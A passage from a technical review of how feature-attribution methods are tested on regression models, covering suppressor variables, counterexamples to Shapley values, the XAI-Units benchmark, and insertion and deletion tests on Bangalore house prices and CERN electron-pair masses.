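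Suppose the flour is 10 grams heavier than average and the bowl 20 grams heavier. Then x₁ = 30, x₂ = 20 and the prediction is 10. With a reference point of zero (average flour in an average bowl), x₁ contributes 30 and x₂ contributes −20. Occlusion, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient all give these numbers, because f is linear. Deleting x₂ (setting it to zero) moves the prediction from 10 to 30, because the predicted flour weight then includes the bowl's extra 20 grams.

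The table adds measures taken over many weighings, assuming z and d are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 grams. "Error" is the mean squared error, which is zero for the intact model.

| Measure | Combined weight x₁ | Bowl's weight x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to this prediction, zero reference | 30 | −20 |
| Contribution, conditional Shapley values | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| Rise in error after setting the input to zero | 200 | 100 |
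| Rise in error after shuffling the input | 400 | 200 |
| Rise in error after retraining without the input | 100 | 50 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 100 | 0 |

Conditional Shapley values define v(S) as the average prediction among weighings that share the known values. A heavy total already suggests a heavy bowl, so the bowl's contribution shrinks but does not fall to zero. Only the covariance in the last row is zero for x₂.

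### Whether the bowl deserves any credit

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) builds on a 2014 paper by Haufe and others, which showed that the weights of a linear model can highlight suppressors. Under the 2023 paper's criterion, a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the target, which depends on the data alone. By that standard, every non-zero entry for x₂ in the table is a false positive.

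People can misinterpret the attributions of a good model. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for what many methods return on a two-feature problem of this kind. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the gradient all give the suppressor a non-zero value. (The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared inputs, which cannot be right for a linear model, but the correct formula also gives a non-zero value in general.) Deletion and shuffling, which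 are popular tests of faithfulness, do the same, so Wilming and colleagues count them among the failures. The methods that return zero for the suppressor, such as the covariance in the table, all use the correlations in the training data. Keeping only the top-ranked features can still leave the suppressor in. If the flour were 10 grams lighter than average and the bowl 20 grams heavier, the contributions would be 10 and −20, and the suppressor would rank first.

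The group's published experiments on suppressors all used classification tasks. The first paper trained linear classifiers on small synthetic images with two classes, and found that most methods failed to distinguish suppressors from informative pixels. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the work to nonlinear problems, again with two classes of image. It tested sixteen methods, and popular ones often did no better than random maps or simple edge detectors. The formulas in the theoretical paper explain a linear score rather than the class label, so most of them also apply to linear regression. The benchmark results do not show how well the methods would work on a regression network.

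On the opposing view, an explanation of the model must include the bowl's weight. If someone mistypes that weight by 50 grams, the predicted flour is wrong by 50 grams, and an attribution of zero would not help anyone find the mistake. If x₂ gets zero, completeness also requires x₁ to get 10, although the model adds all 30 grams of x₁ to its prediction. There is a similar dispute over Shapley values. Wilming and colleagues note that Janzing and others recommend averaging over the missing features while ignoring their correlation with the known ones, which here gives the bowl an attribution of −20.

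People often call an attribution true to the data if it shows which features are related to the target in the world, and true to the model if it shows which features the model used and how. No single number can do both for the bowl.

The association criterion can also exclude inputs that a model needs. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 or −1 at random, and let the target be their product. Neither input alone is associated with the target, so the criterion rules out both, even though a perfect model must use both. One task in *XAI-TRIS* has this structure, since the class depends on whether two shapes in an image have the same sign. No single pixel is associated with the class, and Clark and colleagues can count the pixels of both shapes as important only because their version of the criterion also admits features linked to the target "by construction".

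Faithfulness concerns what the model computes, so a test of it must count a zero for the bowl as an error. The work on suppressors is still a useful warning, because a contribution of −20 is no evidence that the bowl's weight is related to the amount of flour.

### A Shapley value of zero for the decisive input

Even people who agree to explain only the model can disagree about relevance. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, constructed regression models in which the decisive input has a Shapley value of zero. The simplest has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. With the paper's free parameter set to 1/4, its outputs are:

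| x₁ | x₂ | f(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), and its prediction is 1. As long as x₁ stays at 1, the prediction stays at 1, whatever the value of x₂.

Létoffé and colleagues turn this observation into a logical definition. First choose a tolerance δ, the largest change in output that counts as no change. A set S of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their values in x keeps the output within δ of the prediction:

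|f(u) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every input u that agrees with x on S

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. With δ = 0.25, fixing x₁ is sufficient, but fixing x₂ is not, because the output can still rise to 1.5. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₁}, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

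For the Shapley values, let v(S) be the average output over all rows that agree with (1, 1) on S. This gives 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 1.25 with x₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed. Then

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

φ₂ = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The relevant feature gets nothing and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

Critics might blame the jumps in such a small table, so Létoffé and colleagues also built a continuous version, in which both inputs range from 0 to 2. With the same parameter value, and slightly rearranged, it is:

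| Region | f(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ |
| x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + (x₁ − 1) |
| x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + 7(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) |
| x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + (x₁ − 1)(2 − x₂) |

The pieces meet without gaps, and the function is Lipschitz-continuous, which means the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs. When x₁ = 1, every piece returns 1. If all points of the square are equally likely, the four averages for the input (1, 1) are again 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1, so the Shapley values are still 0 and 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues argue that even smoother versions exist, with as many derivatives as one likes.

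The calculation is correct, but Shapley values can be defended on the grounds that they measure something different. The logical definition concerns which features are enough to determine the prediction, while a Shapley value measures how much a feature contributes to the difference between the average prediction of 0.75 and the actual prediction of 1. Fixing x₁ raises the expected prediction by 0.25 if x₂ is still free and lowers it by 0.25 if x₂ is already fixed, so the two effects average to zero. Létoffé and colleagues come close to this point in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), where they note that every choice of v produces different Shapley values. They also define a score as misleading when it disagrees with their notion of relevance, so their verdict on SHAP partly follows from the definition.

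The reply doesn't help a user who reads zero as "no effect". Changing x₁ alone moves the prediction from 1 to 1.5, while changing x₂ alone does not move it, so this user would choose the wrong input to change. For the same reason, ranking features by Shapley values may not give the best order for a deletion test.

For regression, the logical definition also has a weakness, because a feature's relevance depends on the tolerance δ. If δ rises from 0.25 to 0.5, an output of 1.5 counts as unchanged, so fixing x₂ also becomes sufficient. This makes x₂ relevant, although the model is the same.

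The 2026 paper also describes a corrected score, a Shapley value with v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. On the four-row model, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0, as intended. The score is much less useful on the house-price formula. With a tolerance of 1 thousand euros, the only sufficient set contains area, location and age, because the price can change by more than the tolerance if any of them is free to vary. Each feature therefore scores one third. These scores don't show the sizes, signs or units of the contributions, which are 50, 110 and −20 thousand euros.

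Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected score with SHAP only on classifiers. The average overlap between the two rankings, where 1 means identical, ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small data set about irises. The two scores often disagree, as expected from scores with different definitions. The constructed examples prove that the problem can occur when inputs are independent and equally likely, but neither they nor this comparison shows how often it occurs in trained regression models.

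### Networks built by hand

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a simple case and compares the result with a known answer. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to feature attribution. It uses small neural networks with weights set by hand, so that each network performs one simple kind of calculation, and pairs each network with synthetic data. The known answer therefore describes the network being tested, so a mismatch can't be due to a badly trained model, as it could be with the ocean benchmark.

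| Test | What the model does | Regression? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Continuous | adds up weighted inputs | yes |
| Conflicting Features | lets some inputs cancel others | yes |
| Feature Interaction | lets a yes/no input choose the weight of another input | yes |
| Pertinent Negatives | changes the output when certain inputs are zero | yes |
| Shattered Gradients | changes slope abruptly | yes, but without a known answer |
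| Boolean formulas | returns true or false, coded as 1 and −1 | no |
| Uncertainty | predicts a class and ignores some inputs | no |
| Two image tests | predict the class of a shape against a background | no |
| Trigger text | gives a set reply when a prompt contains a certain word | no |

Lee and colleagues ran each test in the first seven rows on 1,000 data points and repeated it five times. For the four regression tests with a known answer, the next table gives the average squared difference between that answer and the attributions for the hand-built networks. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value at the reference point, matched Integrated Gradients on all four.

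| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | Pertinent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| LIME, plain linear fit | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 |

Every method in the table passes the weighted-sum test. The conflict and interaction results depend heavily on how Lee and colleagues defined the known answer, so they may not be a general ranking of the methods. To get that answer, they start from the full input, set the features to zero in a fixed order and record each change in the output.

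In one pair of features from the interaction test, a number x has weight 1 if the switch c is 0 and weight 3 if c is 1. For x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. The benchmark removes x first, which takes the output from 6 to 0, so x gets 6 and c gets 0. If it removed c first, the output would fall from 6 to 2 and then to 0, so c would get 4 and x would get 2. Shapley values average the two orders, which gives 4 to x and 2 to c. The benchmark counts these scores as an error, although the Shapley calculation is exact.

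The conflict test removes the switch first. Suppose x adds 6 to the output and the switch c cancels it, so the output is 0. The known answer is 6 for x and −6 for c, while the exact Shapley values are 3 and −3. Gradient-based methods return 0 for both on the hand-built network, because the conflict makes the gradients zero. All three answers are complete. The answer of 0 and 0 is clearly the least informative, but the choice between 6 and 3 depends on the benchmark's order of removal, not on anything in the network.

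Attribution error also depends on how the network computes the function. When trained networks replaced hand-built ones, the error of Integrated Gradients rose from 0 to 0.084 in the interaction test, close to the 0.074 of sampled Shapley values, and fell from 0.175 to 0.060 in the conflict test. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads a conflict over several neurons, so fewer gradients vanish. The trained networks also predicted imperfectly, which complicates the comparison, but a method's success or failure on a hand-built network may not carry over to one trained on the same task.

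Kernel SHAP did much worse than sampled Shapley values in the conflict test, with an error of 0.470 compared with 0.055, although both methods approximate the same quantity. Lee and colleagues attribute such errors to fitting a linear formula to a nonlinear model. But Kernel SHAP recovers the Shapley values of any model if it uses every mask, so the gap is more likely to come from using too few of the roughly one million masks that 20 inputs allow.

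The Pertinent Negatives test was meant to check whether a method can credit an input whose value of zero is meaningful, such as a heart rate of zero. However, the reference value is also zero, so replacing the input with it changes nothing. The known contribution of such an input is therefore zero, and a method can score perfectly without ever crediting it.

The benchmark's clearest success came from the Uncertainty test, which concerns classification. Some inputs in this test have no effect on the predicted class and should get no credit, but DeepLIFT gave them a great deal, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the fault to the implementation of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular software library. Correcting the calculation reduced the error to zero. The finding doesn't depend on a disputed definition, because an input that can't affect the output should get no credit on any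 account of what the model computes.

### What each test takes relevance to mean

Each kind of test relies on a definition of relevance. Whether the bowl's weight and the input x₂ of the four-row model count as relevant depends on that definition.

| A feature is relevant if it ... | Tests that presuppose this | Bowl's weight | x₂ in the four-row model, at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| is associated with the target on its own | suppressor benchmarks | no | yes |
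| improves a newly trained model | remove-and-retrain tests | yes | yes |
| belongs to a minimal sufficient set | logical tests of relevance | yes | no, if δ is below 0.5 |
| moves the output when the reference value replaces it | deletion tests | yes, −20 | no, 0 |
| gets a share of the change, averaged over all orders | comparisons with Shapley values | yes, −20 | yes, 0.25 |
| gets a share of the change in one fixed order | *XAI-Units* | yes, −20 | 0 or 2, depending on the order |

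(The 0.25 is relative to the average output, and the last entry is relative to the reference point (0, 0).)

The last three definitions agree on the bowl because its model adds one term for each input, as the formula behind the ocean benchmark does. They disagree on x₂ because its effect depends on x₁. When a regression model contains interactions, a tester has to choose a definition before scoring any method, and an attribution that is exact under one definition can fail a test based on another.

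## House prices in Bangalore: deletion and insertion tests for regression

Nobody can write down the correct contributions for a neural network trained on real house prices, but a tester can run the network on altered houses and see whether the features that an attribution ranks highest change the predicted price. Deletion and insertion tests do this one feature at a time. They come from research on image classifiers, and *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2023) adapted them to models that return a number.

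### From pixels to prices

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion tests in *RISE* (2018). Suppose an attribution ranks the pixels of a photograph of a goldfish. The deletion test blanks out the highest-ranked pixels first and records the classifier's probability for "goldfish" after each step. A good ranking makes the probability drop sharply, which leaves a small area under the probability curve. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. A good ranking then makes the probability rise early, so the area is large. Sarpong and Commey point out that both tests are attractive because they need only the model and no known attribution.

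Measuring the area under a curve from the horizontal axis makes sense for probabilities, which cannot fall below 0, but predicted prices have no such natural minimum. In the three-feature example, the reference house costs 230 thousand euros and the explained house 370 thousand, so most of the area under any curve between them does not depend on the order of the features. Regression also has no class label to determine which way the output should move. Hama and colleagues deal with both problems by sorting features by their signed attributions and measuring the area from a sloping line.

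### The test on a three-feature house

The insertion test for regression works as follows:

1. Choose the input to explain, x, and a reference point, x′.
2. Sort the n features by signed attribution, from the one that should raise the output most to the one that should lower it most.
3. Start at x′ and give the features their values from x, one at a time, in that order.
4. Record the model's output at the start and after each replacement.
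5. Join f(x′) to f(x) with a straight line and measure the area between the line and the curve, counting area above the line as positive.

The deletion test reverses the order, so the features that should lower the output most come first, and area below the line counts as positive. Each step in either test swaps one house's value for the other's, so no feature is removed. The path can run from x′ to x or from x to x′ because the attributions change sign with the direction, so the path passes through the same mixtures of the two houses in reverse order.

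Write x⁽ʲ⁾ for the mixture after j replacements, so that x⁽⁰⁾ = x′ and x⁽ⁿ⁾ = x. The area under the curve (AUC) and the area between the curve and the line (ABC) are

AUC = f(x⁽⁰⁾) + f(x⁽¹⁾) + … + f(x⁽ⁿ⁾)

ABC = AUC − (n + 1)/2 · [f(x) + f(x′)]

The subtracted term is the same sum taken along the straight line. For the deletion test, ABC has the opposite sign.

The Shapley values for the example house were 50 for area, 110 for location and −20 for age, so the insertion test added location first and age last.

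| Order of replacement | Outputs, in thousands of euros | AUC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion: location, area, age | 230, 330, 390, 370 | 1,320 | 120 |
| Deletion: age, area, location | 230, 210, 250, 370 | 1,060 | 140 |
| Straight line | 230, 276.7, 323.3, 370 | 1,200 | 0 |

The estate agent's list, (110, 50, −20), puts area before location. Its insertion curve is 230, 270, 390, 370, and its ABC is 60, half that of the Shapley order. ABC is in the same units as the output, and dividing it by n gives an amount per feature, which is 40 thousand euros for the Shapley order.

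The score is easiest to understand when f is additive. The change Δⱼ from replacing feature j is then the same at every point on the path. A feature in position j affects every output from x⁽ʲ⁾ onwards, so

AUC = (n + 1) · f(x′) + Σ (n − j + 1) · Δⱼ

ABC = Σ ((n + 1)/2 − j) · Δⱼ

The weights fall in equal steps from (n − 1)/2 for the first feature to −(n − 1)/2 for the last, so the best order runs from the largest Δ to the smallest. Swapping two neighbours in that order lowers the score by exactly the difference between their effects, so the score drops little if the effects are nearly equal. Most of the score comes from the two ends of the order, where the strongest positive and negative features belong.

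Suppose three features have effects Δ = (5, −1, −4) and the reference output is 10. The insertion curve runs 10, 15, 14, 10. The weights are 1, 0 and −1, which gives

ABC = 1·5 + 0·(−1) − 1·(−4) = 9

The endpoints have equal outputs, so the contributions add up to zero, but the test still gives credit for finding two strong effects that cancel. Hama and colleagues considered making the test's direction depend on which endpoint had the higher output. They rejected this because the direction would be undefined when the outputs are equal, as they are here, and because a tiny change in either output could reverse it.

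The signs of the contributions also matter. Sarpong and Commey say the usual procedure is to sort features by the magnitude of their attributions, which would put the −4 second. The insertion score would then fall from 9 to 6. A deletion test in the same order would score −6, even though every contribution is exactly right.

### What interactions do to the score

For an additive function, the insertion and deletion scores are equal. They were 120 and 140 for the house because area and location interact. For two features, the size of the interaction is

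Δ₁₂ = f(both replaced) − f(only 1 replaced) − f(only 2 replaced) + f(x′)

For area and location, this is 390 − 270 − 330 + 230 = 20. For a larger set, the interaction is what is left after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets. An interaction affects the curve only once the last of its features has changed. If last(u) is the position of that feature for a set u, then

AUC = (n + 1) · f(x′) + Σ (n − last(u) + 1) · Δᵤ

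where the sum runs over single features as well as larger sets. A good order therefore completes positive interactions early and leaves at least one member of each negative interaction until late.

Hama and colleagues use a three-feature example to show that Shapley values don't always give such an order. The separate effects are 3, 2 and 1, and features 1 and 2 have an interaction A. Shapley values split the interaction equally between its members, which gives 3 + A/2, 2 + A/2 and 1. With A = −1.5, they are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so the Shapley order is 1, 2, 3. If the reference output is 0, the six possible orders give these results:

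| Order | Outputs | AUC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (Shapley) | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 3.5, 4.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 4, 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 3, 4.5 | 8.5 | −0.5 |

Once feature 1 is in place, feature 2 adds only 0.5, while feature 3 still adds 1. But the Shapley value of feature 2 is 1.25, because it averages the contribution of 2 before feature 1 is added with the 0.5 afterwards. The Shapley order therefore puts feature 2 ahead of feature 3, even though feature 3 adds more after feature 1. The same reversal happens for any A between −2 and −1. It needs at least three features, because with two the Shapley order is always best.

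The Shapley values in this example are exact, so the missing half point is not an error in the attribution. A Shapley value averages many increments, and the insertion curve includes only one of them. Hama and colleagues regard the two measures as reasonable proxies for each other. A small gap in ABC therefore may not mean that one attribution is less faithful than another.

The Shapley order is guaranteed to be the best for additive functions and for any increasing function of an additive one, such as logistic regression or a price model that adds up terms to predict the logarithm of the price and then exponentiates the total. In these models, the output after k replacements depends only on the sum of k terms, so putting the largest terms first makes every point on the curve as high as possible. Integrated Gradients gives the same order if the increasing function is differentiable.

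### What a random order scores

The six orders in the table have an average ABC of 1, not 0. A random order can therefore get a positive score without containing any information about the model. Hama and colleagues derive its expected value:

E(ABC) = (n + 1)/2 · Σ (1 − |u|)/(1 + |u|) · Δᵤ

Here |u| is the number of features in the set u. The fraction is 0 for a single feature, −1/3 for a pair and −1/2 for a set of three. With n = 3 and one pair interaction of −1.5, the expected score is 2 × (−1/3) × (−1.5) = 1, which matches the table. In a random order, the later of a pair's two features to change does so, on average, about two thirds of the way along the path. A negative interaction therefore takes effect late, which keeps the curve above the line for longer.

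For the example house, the interaction is +20, so a random order averages −13.3 in the insertion test and +13.3 in the deletion test. The Shapley order scored higher on deletion, but it beat the random average by slightly more on insertion (by 133.3, compared with 126.7 on deletion).

Adding the insertion and deletion scores removes this complication. A random order produces the same average curve in both tests. Area above the straight line is positive in the insertion score and negative in the deletion score, so the expected sum for a random order is zero regardless of interactions. The line's own area also cancels, so the sum equals the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC.

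The zero point is useful because raw areas can mislead. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores for 2,000 photographs in four sets of results. Random rankings scored between 0.115 and 0.233. Input×Gradient did worse than the random ranking in three of the four sets, including one where it scored 0.194 and the random ranking scored 0.233.

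### Six attribution methods on 391 houses

Hama and colleagues tested the method on Bangalore house prices from a public data set of houses in Indian cities. According to Baselight's *Housing Prices In Metropolitan Areas Of India*, a copy of the data's description, the prices and amenities were scraped, and a 9 marks missing information about an amenity. Such gaps were common, and Hama and colleagues kept 1,591 complete records out of 6,207 for Bangalore. They left out the column of place names and used 38 inputs, of which floor area and number of bedrooms are continuous and most of the others are yes-or-no features.

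They trained a neural network on 80% of the records and explained its predictions for 391 houses that it had not seen in training. (The remaining fifth of 1,591 would be only 318 houses. A fifth of 1,951 is about 390, so the paper may have swapped two digits.)

They paired each house x with a reference house from the same held-out group. Among the houses that differed from x in at least 12 features, they took the 20 most similar to x and chose the one whose predicted price was furthest from that of x. Requiring 12 differences made the attribution problem hard enough to be a test, and the large price gap gave the attributions something to explain. They kept the houses similar to reduce the risk of unrealistic mixtures.

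Integrated Gradients was difficult to apply to this data because it follows a straight line between two houses, along which yes-or-no features such as having a swimming pool can take fractional values. One alternative is to interpolate between the yes and no values, but this takes on the order of 2ᵐ evaluations for m such features. Another is to switch each feature from no to yes somewhere along the line, but then someone has to choose the order of the switches. Hama and colleagues treated yes and no as 1 and 0 and let the network process the values in between.

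The table gives the average ABC with its standard error in brackets. One unit is 10 million rupees.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 (0.034) | 0.423 (0.032) | 1.051 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.572 (0.033) | 0.422 (0.032) | 0.994 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 (0.032) | 0.425 (0.031) | 0.973 |
| LIME | 0.499 (0.028) | 0.395 (0.032) | 0.894 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.206 (0.027) | 0.185 (0.029) | 0.391 |
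| Random order | −0.020 (0.023) | −0.023 (0.012) | −0.043 |
| Plain gradient | −0.093 (0.026) | −0.098 (0.029) | −0.191 |

Kernel SHAP's insertion score of 0.628 is 6.28 million rupees, or about 165,000 rupees for each of the 38 features. Kernel SHAP was reliably better than Integrated Gradients on insertion, by about 10%. When Hama and colleagues compared the two methods house by house, the average difference was 0.057, with a standard error of 0.007. The standard errors of the two scores themselves are larger, at 0.034 and 0.033, because they mostly reflect differences between houses, which largely cancel out when both methods explain the same houses. On deletion, there was no detectable difference between the methods (0.001, with a standard error of 0.003).

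That small advantage took a lot of computing, with Kernel SHAP using 120,000 masks and Integrated Gradients 500 points along the line. The close scores suggest that treating yes/no features as numbers did little harm here, although another network might behave more erratically between 0 and 1.

The random order scored close to zero in both tests, as it should. This can happen even when a network is far from additive, because positive and negative interactions can cancel in the expected score. This network can't be additive on these houses, since Kernel SHAP's insertion and deletion scores differ and additivity would make them equal.

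The table does not show the highest possible score, so readers cannot tell whether 0.628 is close to that maximum or only half of it. For two houses that differ in 12 features, a tester could run the network on all the possible mixtures, of which there are only 2¹² = 4,096, and find the order with the largest area. This would show how much of the available score each method obtained, at least for pairs with few differences.

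The averages also hide a lot of variation between houses. A small number of houses had much larger areas than the rest, and these strongly affect a mean measured in rupees. For some houses, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients had very different results on one test but similar results on the other, so running only one test can miss a disagreement.

### Right order, wrong amounts

An attribution affects ABC only through its ranking of the features. On the example house, the plain gradient ranks location first and age last, as the Shapley values do, so it also scores 120 on insertion and 140 on deletion. These are the best possible scores, even though the gradient attributes no effect to age.

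The test uses the amounts by which the model's output changes, so a serious mistake in the order lowers the ABC more than a trivial one. But a high ABC doesn't show that the sizes of the attributions are right. If an attribution indicates that a lift added 400,000 rupees to a price, a tester has to check that figure separately.

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) make use of the score's dependence on order by training a second neural network to produce rankings of pixels that maximise the area directly. During training, they treat the numbers the network assigns to pixels as unnormalised log-probabilities of selecting each one. These numbers aren't meant to be amounts of output, and the score doesn't require them to be. On image classifiers, the method scored better on average than the established methods they compared it with, as one would expect,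 since it was trained on the score itself.

Their analysis also shows that if the best set of k features is always contained in the best set of k + 1, then the order with the largest area has the best set of k as its first k features, for every k. This condition can fail when features work only in combination. If one feature adds 3 alone, while two others add nothing alone but 8 together, the best single feature is not part of the best pair. No order can then give the best set at every size, even when the function is completely known.

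### The advantage of sharing a reference point

The four methods with the highest scores in Bangalore all use the reference house to calculate attributions, while Input×Gradient and the plain gradient do not. Hama and colleagues acknowledge that the lower scores of these two methods are unsurprising, since the test measures the change between x and that same reference.

To see how large the handicap can be, suppose one amenity, a lift, always adds w to a price, and the model receives 1 if there is a lift and 0 if not.

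| Lift in x | Lift in x′ | Correct contribution | Plain gradient | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | w | w | w |
| no | yes | −w | w | 0 |
| yes | yes | 0 | w | w |
| no | no | 0 | w | 0 |

The gradient is right in one row and Input×Gradient in two. Up to 26 of the 38 inputs could be the same in both houses, and these inputs should get exactly zero. A method that ignores the reference house can still place them at the top of the list, where they take up steps without moving the price. This probably explains much of the gap between the methods, and why Input×Gradient did better than the plain gradient. It doesn't explain why the gradient scored slightly below a random order. (Hama and colleagues scaled the gradient by the standard deviation of each input, which also takes no account of the two houses.)

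Multiplying the gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ would give the correct contribution in all four rows. Comparing this product with Integrated Gradients would show how much is lost by using only the slope at x instead of the slopes along the whole line. The published scores combine this loss with the effect of ignoring the reference.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show that the way a test replaces inputs can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. If the test replaces inputs with zero, each step removes wᵢxᵢ from the output, so the best order comes from methods that rank features by wᵢxᵢ, such as Input×Gradient, occlusion, and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each input, each step adds wᵢ/2 on average. The best order then depends only on the weights,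 and the plain gradient gives that order because it consists of exactly those weights.

(Their proof for the noise case puts the largest weights first in a deletion test, which would make the output rise fastest when it should fall. With the signed order of Hama and colleagues, a deletion test starts with the smallest weights, and the conclusion holds.)

Adding the insertion and deletion scores does not remove this dependence. Picard and colleagues scored 12 methods on an image classifier by insertion minus deletion, using 10 kinds of replacement, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. The Bangalore scores therefore compare Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME, which all used the same reference houses, more fairly with each other than with the two gradient methods.

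## Electron collisions at CERN: the effect of reference points and dependent inputs

In the Bangalore experiment, Hama and colleagues picked every reference house by the same rule, so we cannot tell how much the scores depended on that rule. Their second experiment tests one network with three rules. The network's inputs are also related by exact formulas, so it is easy to tell when a test has created an input that could never occur.

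### Sixteen features with the information of eight

The data describe collisions at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that produced two electrons (or positrons, their positively charged counterparts). The network predicts the pair's invariant mass, which physicists calculate from the pair's total energy and momentum. All the masses in the data lie between 2 and 110 gigaelectronvolts (GeV).

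For each electron, the network receives eight features: its energy E, its momentum in three directions (pₓ, p_y and p_z), its transverse momentum p_t, its pseudorapidity (a measure of its angle to the beam), its angle φ around the beam, and its charge, which is 1 or −1. The three momenta determine four of the others. For example:

p_t² = pₓ² + p_y²

pₓ = p_t · cos φ

E² ≈ pₓ² + p_y² + p_z²

Only the momenta and the charges are independent, which makes eight features out of 16. The mass M also follows from the momenta, with an average error of 0.6%:

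M² ≈ (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

Hama and colleagues trained the network on 79,931 collisions and explained its predictions for 2,000 others. With 16 features, they could run Kernel SHAP on all 65,536 possible masks, so its attributions here are exact Shapley values.

Suppose the two electrons have momenta (30, 40, 0) and (−30, −40, 0). Each has a transverse momentum and an energy of 50, and the mass is 100 GeV. A test then sets pₓ of the first electron to 0 and leaves the other features unchanged. The electron's transverse momentum is still listed as 50, although the new momenta imply 40. The mass formula gives 95 GeV with the listed energy and 85 GeV with the energy recalculated from the momenta. These two calculations agree on every real collision, so the training data don't determine which one the network learns. Its prediction for the altered collision depends on which of the redundant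 features it uses, and there is no correct mass to compare it with.

### Three rules for the reference collision

The first rule picks a similar case with a very different prediction, as the Bangalore rule does, but also requires the reference collision x′ to differ from x in all 16 features. The second rule pairs collisions at random. These pairs differ in 15 features on average rather than 16, mostly because their charges often match. The third rule uses the same reference for every x, an invented collision with the average value of each feature. Its charges are close to zero, which is impossible for an electron. Its momenta are probably inconsistent too, because if electrons fly off evenly in all directions around the beam, pₓ and p_y average about zero, while p_t is never negative and averages well above zero.

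The table gives the average ABC in GeV for insertion and deletion.

| Method | Nearby: insertion | Nearby: deletion | Random pair: insertion | Random pair: deletion | Average point: insertion | Average point: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 18.5 | 16.8 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 23.5 | 7.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18.3 | 16.3 | 28.4 | 10.6 | 21.5 | 6.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 18.1 | 16.6 | 26.7 | 11.5 | 21.3 | 7.3 |
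| LIME | 17.3 | 15.8 | 27.0 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| Input×Gradient | 7.6 | 7.9 | 14.7 | 1.8 | 21.6 | 6.0 |
| Plain gradient | −1.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | −5.6 | 4.8 | −4.0 |
| Random order | −0.4 | −0.3 | 3.8 | −3.8 | 4.2 | −4.3 |

Kernel SHAP has the highest score in every column, but other results depend heavily on the rule for choosing reference points. LIME scores 27.0 on insertion with random pairs, slightly above DeepLIFT, but only 11.9 with the average point. Hama and colleagues note that the average point is unphysical, but they do not explain why it lowers LIME's score so much more than Kernel SHAP's.

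Input×Gradient improves from 14.7 to 21.6 between the same two columns, probably because every input was standardised, which makes zero, the method's built-in reference, equal to each feature's average. The third rule is therefore the only one under which the method and the test have the same reference point. Under that rule, the method multiplies the slope at x by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is the comparison missing from the Bangalore results. It matches Integrated Gradients on insertion and scores about 13% lower on deletion. On this network, using only the slope at x works nearly as well as using the slopes along the whole line.

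With the average point, the plain gradient's insertion score is 4.8, only slightly better than the 4.2 of a random order. With random pairs, the gradient's score of 1.7 is positive but worse than that of a random order.

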